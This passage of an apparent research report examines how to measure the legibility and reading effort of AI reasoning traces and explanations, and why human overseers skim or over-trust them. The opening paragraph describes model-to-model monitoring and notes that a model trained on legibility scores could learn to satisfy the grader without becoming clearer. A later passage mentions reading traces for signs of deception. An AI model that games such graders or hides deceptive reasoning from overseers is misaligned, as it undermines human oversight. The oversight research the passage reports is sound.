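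Later researchers have used weaker readers to measure legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, study reasoning traces for uses such as one model monitoring another, and Sullivan and Koller based their cut-off test partly on this work. Emmons and colleagues advise against any training on their legibility and coverage scores, because a model might learn to satisfy the grader without becoming easier to understand. Kirchner and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the legibility tax: let the model reason without constraints, then have it write a separate proof for the reader. The overseer could check the proof, but the proof wouldn't necessarily describe how the model reached its answer.

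### Comparing a grader with human readers

The contractors' results are some evidence that a model can stand in for a human reader, at least for school maths. But a language model can also follow text that people can't, as the compression method shows, and it may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's ability affects which steps a trace can skip and still get full marks for coverage. A more capable grader could therefore give the same trace a higher score, even though the trace would be no easier for the overseer to follow.

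A legibility score also doesn't measure how long a person will need, how hard they will find the reading, or whether they will notice a mistake. A developer could find out by giving a sample of traces to the people who will review them and timing them. The cut-off test works on people too, since an overseer who has read 80% of a trace and can say where it is heading has probably followed it. If overseers often can't do this with traces that the grader scores at 4, the developer shouldn't rely on the grader.

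## Measuring mental effort in the reader

A developer who times overseers reading a sample of traces learns how long they take but not how much effort they make. Two engineers can both spend six minutes on a code change, one reading comfortably and the other struggling to keep four conditions in mind. To measure effort, researchers ask readers to rate it, give them a second task to do while they read, or record physiological signals.

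### NASA-TLX

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done. Its six scales each run from 0 to 100 in steps of five. NASA developed it in the 1980s, originally for aviation. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations.

In the full version, people also go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. NASA's manual uses the number of times a person chose a scale, from 0 to 5, as its weight. Suppose our engineer has just reviewed a code change with a long explanation:

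| Scale | What it asks about | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, remembering, searching | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from good (0) to poor (100) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work | 65 | 3 | 195 |
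| Frustration | Irritation, stress, discouragement | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **300** | **15** | **985** |

The unweighted score, or Raw TLX, is the average of the six ratings. The weighted score divides the last column's total by the sum of the weights:

$$\text{raw} = \frac{300}{6} = 50, \qquad \text{weighted} = \frac{985}{15} \approx 65.7.$$

The scores differ mainly because desk work takes almost no physical effort, which lowers the raw average but has no weight in the weighted one. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) reports a similar gap among seven people who had answered a question about a chart. Their ratings averaged 51.81 raw and 65.29 weighted.

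Many researchers now leave out the weights. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found that across 29 studies comparing raw and weighted scores, the raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, "so it seems you can take your pick". But a raw score from one study isn't comparable with a weighted score from another.

In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's small study, the full questionnaire took a median of 156 seconds to complete and the raw version took 81. At 81 seconds each, rating all sixty code changes would take 81 minutes of the engineer's six hours, so rating a sample makes more sense.

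The performance scale causes mistakes because it runs from good to poor, while the others run from low to high. If the engineer marked 70 to mean a job well done, the weighted score would rise to 71. The time-pressure rating depends on the queue as much as on the explanation. On a quiet day the engineer might rate it 10 instead of 70, and the weighted score would fall to 49.7 for the same explanation. The separate ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration are more useful than the total for comparing explanations.

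A single score is also hard to interpret. Hart wrote that researchers were a long way from a "redline" above which workload is too high. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of how human–computer interaction researchers use the questionnaire, cites two groups of people who did nothing but wait and still scored 12.0 and 14.8. It also cites evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

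Babaei and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 98 people typed with a single key, pressing it when the right group of letters lit up. The lights moved twice as fast for half of them, who had to wait through about twice as many steps per letter. Yet their average raw score was 48, against 52 for the slower version, and the difference wasn't significant. This may be because each person tried only one speed. Hart warns that people tend to fit their ratings to the range of tasks they have experienced. A study of two explanations should therefore have the same overseers rate both, with half of them seeing each version first.

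### The Paas scale

Educational psychologists often use a shorter instrument, which Fred Paas introduced in 1992. It has one question, about how much mental effort the person invested in the task. The score is the number the person picks, from 1 ("very, very low mental effort") through 5 ("neither low nor high") to 9 ("very, very high"). Universität Duisburg-Essen lists all nine answers.

An overseer could give this rating in a few seconds after every review. But the rating can't separate the kinds of load, and it describes the reader more than the explanation. *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement* quotes a definition by Paas and colleagues in which mental effort is the capacity a person "actually" gives to a task, so someone who gives up on a hard maze after ten seconds has made very little effort.

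When readers are asked to rate their effort also affects the ratings. Schmeck, Opfermann and colleagues compared ratings given immediately after each problem with a single rating at the end, and found that the more complex problems seemed to predict the final rating best. An engineer who gives one rating at the end of the day may mostly be describing the few worst explanations.

### Response time and a second task

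Researchers can estimate mental effort from response time, without a questionnaire. A program records the seconds between the explanation appearing on the screen and the overseer's decision, and researchers compare the averages for different explanations. Some include only the times for correct answers, as in the experiments with rules about aliens, so that quick guesses don't make an explanation look easy. The measure fails if the overseer is interrupted or decides without reading.

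Choosing explanations by speed alone can favor ones that readers trust too much. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared ways of explaining an AI system's output to people sorting security alerts. Counterfactual explanations, which showed what would change the output, improved accuracy but took longer and had the highest workload ratings. Plain-language explanations were the fastest, but novices tended to trust them too much.

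A second task can measure effort while people are still reading. For example, the overseer presses a button whenever a tone sounds, and the score is how much reading slows the response. Suppose an engineer responds in 400 milliseconds when not reading, in 450 while reading the debt policy as a table, and in 600 while reading it as three sentences. The delays of 50 and 200 milliseconds suggest that the sentences leave less attention to spare than the table does. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that a second task can reveal a difference even when people do the main task equally well.

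However, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthetic TLX* that the second task can make the main one harder. Choosing a suitable second task is also difficult. According to multiple resource theory, which Babaei and colleagues summarise, two tasks interfere more when they need the same mental resources. Responding to a tone uses few of the resources that reading needs, so it may not measure all of the load. Remembering spoken words would compete with reading more directly, but would also change how well people understood the explanation.

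### Pupils and brain waves

People's pupils widen when they think hard. Researchers record pupil diameter with an eye tracker and subtract the diameter at rest. Pupils also react to light, so a page with more white space can change the measurement even if it is no easier to understand.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers calculate its strength in different frequency bands, and commonly take strong high-frequency (beta) activity as a sign of high workload. But Matthews and colleagues describe studies in which harder tasks increased beta activity and others in which they reduced it.

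They also cite an experiment in which readings from five kinds of physiological sensor were largely unrelated to one another and to people's ratings. If the sensors all measured workload, their readings should agree more often. Kuo and colleagues say that researchers have no consensus on which signals are most reliable. Given the equipment required, a review team has little reason to start with physiological sensors.

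### How people rated reasoning traces

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used part of NASA-TLX to compare four kinds of reasoning:

- **R1 traces** are the original reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which is often long-winded.
- **Summaries** are versions of those traces that another model, GPT-4o-mini, condensed to under 100 words.
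- **Explanations** are justifications that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the question, the trace and the answer.
- **Correct traces** come from an algorithm that picks out the facts needed to answer the question.

The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States, 25 for each kind. Each person saw five short lists of facts about someone's life, each with a question about the timing of events, along with the model's answer and the reasoning. After each list, they rated six statements from 1 to 5, such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion". At the end, they rated mental demand, effort and frustration, also from 1 to 5.

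| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Average of all six statements | 3.40 | 4.48 | 4.28 | 4.77 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1 traces also had the highest effort rating. Among the other three, people reported the most effort with the correct traces (2.86) and the least with the explanations (2.17), so the correct traces weren't the easiest on every scale.

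Bhambri and colleagues call the individual ratings medians, but they are probably averages. The median of 25 whole-number ratings is a whole number, so it can't be 4.65. The significance tests are also puzzling, because they show no significant difference in mental demand between R1 traces and the summaries or explanations, although the gap is more than 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The pattern across the table is consistent enough to believe, but the exact figures warrant some caution.

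The researchers also trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of reasoning and tested them on the same type of question. Training on the R1 traces produced the highest accuracy for three of the four models. The correct traces, which people had rated the easiest to follow, produced lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations for all four. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose traces for their effect on the model and produce separate explanations for users.

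These ratings look quite different from the near-perfect legibility scores that an AI grader gave DeepSeek-R1's traces. The figures aren't directly comparable because the questions were different, but the grader also ignored length, while the people had to read the full traces.

Participants did not have to find a wrong answer or show that they had understood the reasoning, so their ratings measure how clear the traces felt. The separate groups may also have used the scale differently, as in the typing experiment, though that alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

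### When low effort means no effort

Mental-demand ratings, tone-response tasks and eye tracking can all make an unread explanation look like an easy one. Someone who approves a code change without opening the explanation can honestly rate its mental demand at 0. They would also respond promptly to every tone, and an eye tracker would probably record small pupils.

People who report less effort can also perform worse. In three vigilance tests, where people watched for occasional signals, Matthews and colleagues report that participants who reported more effort performed better, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.32. Higher overall workload scores were associated with significantly worse performance on only four of the ten performance measures in their table.

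Pay can also distort the ratings. This may have happened in the alien experiments, where people earned more for working faster. An overseer with a daily quota has a similar incentive to rate short explanations higher.

People can also read an explanation and misjudge how much they understood. GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate. In an experiment with law school admission questions, workload ratings stayed level while accuracy fell.

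In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil called this kind of mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps people hadn't noticed. Ratings for procedures and film plots dropped little or not at all.

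Chromik and colleagues tested for the illusion with AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They recruited 40 people for supervised sessions and 107 online workers, none of them technical users. Participants saw how much each factor had raised or lowered individual predictions, and had to work out from this how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had tested it.

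An overseer who has read the factors behind sixty credit scores could easily feel familiar with the model until they have to predict the next applicant's score. It is therefore better to ask overseers for a prediction or an explanation before they rate their understanding.

### Forecasting workload with simulated readers

Developers would save time if they could estimate workload before anyone read an explanation, but people's forecasts are not entirely reliable. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted the NASA-TLX ratings for tasks done with AI help. Their average prediction didn't differ significantly from the actual ratings, but they underestimated mental demand and two other items.

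Kuo and colleagues tried using AI agents to make the forecast, a method they call Synthetic TLX. They recruited 162 people to draft emails, shop on a mock website or solve a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did three versions of one task: a basic version, one that was inherently more complex, and one that was presented worse. They filled in the raw questionnaire after each version.

Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro then rated the same tasks. Some only read the materials, while others wrote the emails, clicked through the website or questioned the chatbot. Agents either imagined being a person or estimated a person's workload as an AI. Those that did the task while imagining being a person agreed best with people, with a correlation of up to 0.834 between average ratings. Some of that agreement may be easy to achieve, because it includes differences between the six scales, and some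 of these are easy to guess, such as the low physical effort of shopping online.

The actual scores could be far apart. The table shows them for the best kind of agent, converted to averages from 0 to 100.

| Task | Version | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Basic | 48.0 | 9.5 |
| | More complex | 52.9 | 15.4 |
| | Worse presentation | 51.4 | 18.6 |
| Website | Basic | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| | More complex | 26.4 | 30.8 |
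| | Worse presentation | 33.5 | 25.1 |

The agent's forecast for drafting a basic email was lower than the scores from people who had only been waiting. Kuo and colleagues reduced such errors by fitting a straight line from the agent's scores to the human ones. But they seem to have fitted and tested the line on the same ratings, so the improvement doesn't show how well the line would work for a new task.

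The website results are the most discouraging for someone designing explanations. In the badly presented version, item names appeared only when the shopper moved the mouse over them, and sizes were shown as numbers explained in a separate guide. People found this version harder than the more complex one, while the agents showed the reverse. An explanation full of codes with the key on another page would place a similar burden on an overseer, and a simulated reader might underestimate that burden. The agents also reversed people's order for the email task, as did Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5, though the difference between the two harder versions wasn't significant for people.

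Kuo and colleagues conclude that agents may be able to tell whether a change makes a task harder, but may not reliably rank two changes. They don't propose using agents in place of human studies. They excluded 26 submissions that showed too little effort, such as email tasks finished in under ten minutes. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the workload of doing a task properly, but it means the forecasts don't describe people who skim.

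### Telling a light explanation from an unread one

An overseer's time and effort rating become much easier to interpret alongside a short test of understanding. Suppose four engineers each read a different 150-word explanation, rate their effort on the Paas scale and answer ten yes-or-no questions about it:

| What happened | Time | Effort (1 to 9) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and found easy | 40 seconds | 2 | 9 |
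| Barely read | 6 seconds | 2 | 5 |
| Found hard but understood | 150 seconds | 7 | 9 |
| Found hard and misunderstood | 150 seconds | 7 | 5 |

The effort rating is the same for the easy explanation and the unread one. Reading time distinguishes them here, since most adults need at least 30 seconds to read 150 words, but it wouldn't if the second engineer had left the page open without reading it. This engineer's five correct answers out of ten are what guessing would produce, so they learned little or nothing. The effort rating becomes useful once readers of two explanations have scored better than guessing on both, because it can then show which one people understood with less effort.

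Answering the questions has to require reading the explanation. If engineers who have never seen it also get nine right, the questions measure prior knowledge. Some of the reviews should also contain known errors so that the company can measure hits and false alarms.

People who expect questions will probably read more carefully than usual. The times and ratings from such a test therefore measure the time and effort it takes to read the explanation properly. The company still needs the times from ordinary reviews to find out whether anyone reads it that way.

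## Why overseers skip or skim explanations

People often skim a text even when someone is paying them to read it. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how far AI models' answers shift towards what the user seems to believe. To check the AI judges that did the scoring, they asked 99 people to read models' responses and rate how strongly each one supported a claim. The median response had 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read at 250 words per minute, but people spent a median of 49 seconds. Of the 1,883 ratings, 71% took less than the estimated reading time, and only 45% passed both attention checks.

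Some of these people may read fast, but the estimate already assumes a reading speed slightly above the adult average. If everyone had read the whole response, about half of the ratings at most should have taken less time than estimated. Reading 340 words in 49 seconds requires a speed of 416 words per minute and leaves no time to choose a rating. The skimming might have been worse without a timer that made people wait for a quarter of the estimated reading time.

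These were online workers rating text, and the first paragraph may sometimes have been enough to rate it. The timings don't show how many errors an overseer would miss by reading this way, or why people do it.

### When reading pays

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh, perhaps subconsciously, whether an explanation is worth the effort. Engaging with it takes time and concentration, but gives them a better chance of catching an error than simply accepting the AI's output, which takes almost no effort.

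A simple inequality expresses this choice. Reading an explanation pays when

$$q\,(h_1 - h_0)\,L > w\,t,$$

where *q* is the share of outputs that are wrong, $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the hit rates without and with reading, *L* is the loss from a missed error, *t* is the reading time and *w* is the cost of the reader's time.

As an invented example, suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, each missed error costs £10, and reading the explanations raises the share of errors an overseer catches from 20% to 60%. Reading a hundred explanations would then catch two extra errors and save £20, or 20p per explanation. If the overseer's time costs £24 an hour, or 40p a minute, reading an explanation saves money only if it takes less than 30 seconds. Even a 150-word justification takes 38 seconds to read, so reading it would cost more than it saves.

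The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Invented case | Longest reading time that pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 30 seconds |
| Only 1% of outputs are wrong | 6 seconds |
| Reading raises the hit rate only to 30% | 7.5 seconds |
| A missed error costs £1,000 | 50 minutes |

A more accurate AI system thus gives people less reason to read each explanation, although any single error does as much harm as before. The loss also depends on who bears it. A missed bug might cost a company £1,000 but earn the engineer only a reprimand, which the engineer would pay £10 to avoid. The company would want the engineer to read for up to 50 minutes, while the engineer would have reason to read for at most 30 seconds.

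False alarms reduce the benefit of reading. If reading led the overseer to reject one more good output in every hundred, at a cost of £5 each, the limit in the first case would fall from 30 seconds to about 23. Before reading the explanation, the overseer also has to guess most of these numbers, including how useful it will be.

### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by having 731 online participants solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw an explanation that showed the path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the mistake.

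The researchers changed something different in each study:

1. The size of the maze, from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50, and whether people saw the path highlighted or only the suggested exit (340 people).
2. The form of the explanation, with written directions such as "left, up, right, up" in place of the highlighted path (170 new people, compared with those from the first study).
3. How obvious a mistake was, with a path that stopped at the wall or turned blue after it (31 new people).
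4. The bonus for each correct maze, either 1 cent or 50 cents (114 people).
5. The pay people could give up in return for an explanation (76 people).

They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The table shows how much each change reduced it.

| Change | Maze | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
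| | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| | Large | **1.74** | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| | Large, with bonuses | **2.47** | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Highlighting the path instead of writing it out | Medium | **1.63** | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| | Large | **1.63** | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Raising the bonus from 1 to 50 cents | Large | **0.93** | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The intervals for the results in bold exclude zero. The estimates appear to be differences in log-odds, so a reduction of 1.74 divides the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 5.7. If people accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the highlighted path, they would accept about 15% with it.

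The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, where people could find the exit about as easily as they could check the path. In large mazes, checking the path was much less work than finding the exit.

The result for written directions is the most important one for anyone designing explanations. The directions described the same path as the highlighting, so they contained everything a person needed to find the mistake. Yet in an exploratory analysis, people given the directions overrelied as much as people given no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. Matching a long list of directions to the squares was apparently too much work.

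In the third study, the 15 people shown a path that turned blue after a wall accepted none of the wrong suggestions. With so few people, the true acceptance rate could still be a few percent. The blue marking is also an unrealistic explanation, since an AI system that could mark its own mistakes could usually avoid making them.

In the fifth study, people could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to estimate how many credits an explanation was worth. In medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one, a difference of just under two cents. They also valued a highlighted path 17 credits more in a medium maze than in a small one.

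Without a path to check, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. They may have decided not to check, but they may also have tried, got lost and accepted the suggestion. The effect of the bonus is better evidence that people choose whether to check, because the bonus changed only the reward.

Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs. They stopped both studies early because the effects looked small. In the five-paragraph version without explanations, at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching. The researchers concluded that five paragraphs were too easy to skim for the explanation to save much effort. That is plausible, but it means they found the effect only after moving to a task that suited it better.

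Professionals seem to make similar calculations. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they had no time for explanations of predictions about individual patients, and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. Reading one validation study would take longer than reading one explanation, but would inform every later decision.

### Habit and interruption

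Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people form a general rule about whether to follow the AI and rarely analyse each recommendation. In their view, people may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. If so, a clearer explanation won't help much unless something interrupts the habit of relying on the rule.

Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In medicine, they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them on people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photo of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some participants had to click to see the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Others saw the suggestion and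 explanation immediately, or had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people.

| | No AI | Explanation at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Forcing didn't significantly improve results across all meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. If failures to find it count as false alarms, *d'* rises from roughly 0.2 with immediate explanations to 0.5 with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have improved people's judgement as well as making them more suspicious, though both *d'* values are very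 low.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so overseers allowed to choose the screen they like most might pick the one on which they miss the most errors. Forcing a 30-second wait before each of the engineer's sixty code changes would also take up half an hour of the six hours available.

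Later evidence on forcing is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered questions about meals for diabetics, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of support. In 203 cases, people answered correctly at first and then saw a wrong suggestion from the AI. They switched to a wrong answer in 94 of those cases, so committing to an answer first evidently didn't protect them very well. Accuracy didn't improve significantly when people reported their own confidence or when the AI asked them reflective questions. With only 18 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

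It is hard to design an experiment that distinguishes habit from a weighing of effort against benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it take more effort to rely on the AI, but elsewhere in the same paper they suggest that it makes the task harder. If an interruption can count as either kind of added effort, the effort account is difficult to refute. Still, the effect of the bonus is hard to explain if people accept suggestions purely out of habit. Both accounts could also be true, since an overseer could develop a habit of skipping explanations after many outputs for which reading them wasn't worth the effort.

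### Need for cognition

If skipping depends on how unpleasant people find mental effort, people who enjoy that effort should read more of an explanation. Psychologists call this enjoyment need for cognition and measure it with a short questionnaire that includes statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems."

Buçinca and colleagues split participants into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. High scorers did better overall, but with immediate explanations they chose the AI's wrong ingredient more often than low scorers (77% of the time versus 50%). Low scorers made more mistakes of their own. Forcing helped both halves find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only high scorers became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement.

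However, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no significant difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or in how difficult they found the decisions. Their 288 participants each judged eight loan applications, with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less in complex tasks. It may also matter mainly when people have to request an explanation or answer first, which would fit some of the earlier studies they review. Vasconcelos and colleagues also found no clear sign that the trait changed the benefit of explanations in large mazes. A company would have little basis for choosing overseers by this questionnaire.

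The loan study also shows that people can misjudge when to check. Participants relied more on the AI and reported less cognitive load when it displayed high confidence. But the researchers had chosen applications on which the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones. The displayed confidence therefore led people to check less where errors were more common, although relying more on a confident system is reasonable if its confidence predicts its accuracy.

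### Cheaper to check than to work out

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. Finding a path through a maze may require exploring most of it, but checking a proposed path only requires following it.

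They looked for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either did alone, and listed 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Results | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all five |
| No | 21 | No, in all 21 |
| No | 3 | Yes, but also without explanations |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two kinds of multiple-choice question with interactive explanations. The failures included predicting reoffending, income and apartment prices, mostly with explanations that showed how much each feature had influenced the AI. Someone who learns that age raised a prediction of reoffending still can't tell from that whether the person will reoffend.

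The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, when the results of the experiments were already public. Some of their decisions are debatable. They put written justifications for questions about long documents among the failures, and interactive ones for a similar task among the successes. A stronger test would measure how long people take to check an answer and how long they take to work it out themselves, then use the difference to predict the results of new experiments.

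The same kind of explanation can make an answer easy to check in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. Many explanations fall between these two cases. Fok and Weld suggest that even 90% of a path through a maze might save enough work to be useful. If a suggested path goes through a wall, the reader can tell that the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out.

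An explanation can also expose a fatal flaw without helping anyone verify the answer. If a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust its diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI can be wrong for plausible reasons. The doctor might also reject a correct diagnosis that the AI reached for bad reasons. Even a doctor who rightly rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to make one from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time.

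If people can check answers perfectly, even a poor AI can help. In an example from Fok and Weld, Avery sorts images into a thousand categories with 80% accuracy, and an AI with only 10% accuracy gives explanations that always reveal whether its answer is right. Avery accepts the AI's correct answers and sorts the remaining images alone, which raises overall accuracy to 82%. But Avery has to check ten answers on average to find each correct one, so the gain is worthwhile only if checking takes very little effort.

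Fok and Weld limit their claim to individual decisions. A list of weights may not help someone verify a single loan refusal, but it can show an auditor that the model uses a forbidden factor. They also argue that an explanation of a single answer needn't be faithful, since a valid path leads out of a maze however the AI found it. But faithfulness does matter when an overseer reads a reasoning trace to find out whether a model was trying to deceive someone.

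An engineer might take as long to check a paragraph about why a change fixes a crash as to check the code itself. Running the old and new versions on an input that caused the crash takes seconds and shows whether the change fixed it for that input. The engineer would still have to check whether the change had broken something else.

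## Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch its mistakes

Seeing how a model works might help overseers find errors in its reasoning when they have no quick way to check its output. A loan officer, for example, can't test a loan the way an engineer can run a code change to see whether it fixes a crash. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on 3,800 people. In three of the four experiments, people who could see inside the model corrected its worst mistakes less than people who couldn't.

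### Estimating apartment prices

The participants were online workers who estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model's prediction. They saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The model multiplied each fact it used by a weight, called a coefficient, and added up the results.

The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants saw the coefficients or only the prediction. They built the two models to give the same rounded predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences between the groups came from how they presented the model.

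The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. After practising on ten apartments, people with a model went through three steps for each of twelve new ones:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
2. See the prediction.
3. Estimate the selling price.

The first ten apartments were ordinary. The table gives the average results for them, in thousands of dollars.

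| What people saw | Error in guessing the prediction | Distance of own estimate from the prediction | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

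The first column measures simulatability, and people who saw two coefficients did best by a wide margin. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than the other groups did, and their price estimates were no more accurate. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate on these apartments than they were.

People who saw eight coefficients did worst in all three columns. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, but the same group also did worst in the second experiment. Seeing how the model made its prediction had a small effect on price estimates, much smaller than the effect of having a prediction at all. The largest gap between groups with a model was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price, while people without a model were off by almost $100,000 more than people with one.

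### The third bathroom

The last two apartments each had one bedroom and too many bathrooms. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers invented, had three in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced both too high.

People who saw the coefficients estimated the price of the three-bathroom apartment at about $1.43 million on average. People who didn't see them estimated about $1.3 million, a larger correction to the model's inflated price. The researchers repeated the experiment on 750 new people with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants, and got the same result.

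This is strange, because anyone who could see the coefficients could read that each bathroom added $350,000 to the model's price, next to a description of a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers had used the same coefficients to work out which apartments the model would overprice. Seeing the coefficients therefore helped people who were looking for weaknesses in the model, but not people judging one price after another.

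People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model when it was badly wrong, but no closer when it was a good guide. This means, roughly, that they caught fewer of its mistakes and raised no fewer false alarms. The coefficients therefore seem to have made people's judgement worse, not just made them more trusting and reluctant to object.

The two-bathroom apartment seems to contradict this, because the four groups' estimates were about equally far from the model's predictions. The researchers suggest the apartment wasn't unusual enough. But in both experiments, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from its actual selling price. The two measures can disagree because distance from the model's prediction ignores direction. Someone who thought the apartment was worth even more than the model's inflated price would count as having corrected it. The researchers took direction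 into account in their fourth experiment.

### Overload or misdirected attention

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload kept people from noticing the odd apartments. Two further experiments are relevant to this explanation.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the predictions and revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

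$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4.

The groups gave the model about the same weight on ordinary apartments. This time, people who saw the coefficients were not significantly worse at correcting the price of either unusual apartment. Estimating the price first may have made them look carefully at each apartment.

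However, the new procedure also changed which number was on the screen when people gave their final estimate. In the first two experiments, it was their guess of the model's price. Those who understood the two-feature model had correctly guessed a high price, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, an effect known as anchoring. In the third experiment, it was their own first estimate. Anchoring could therefore explain the improvement even if there was no overload.

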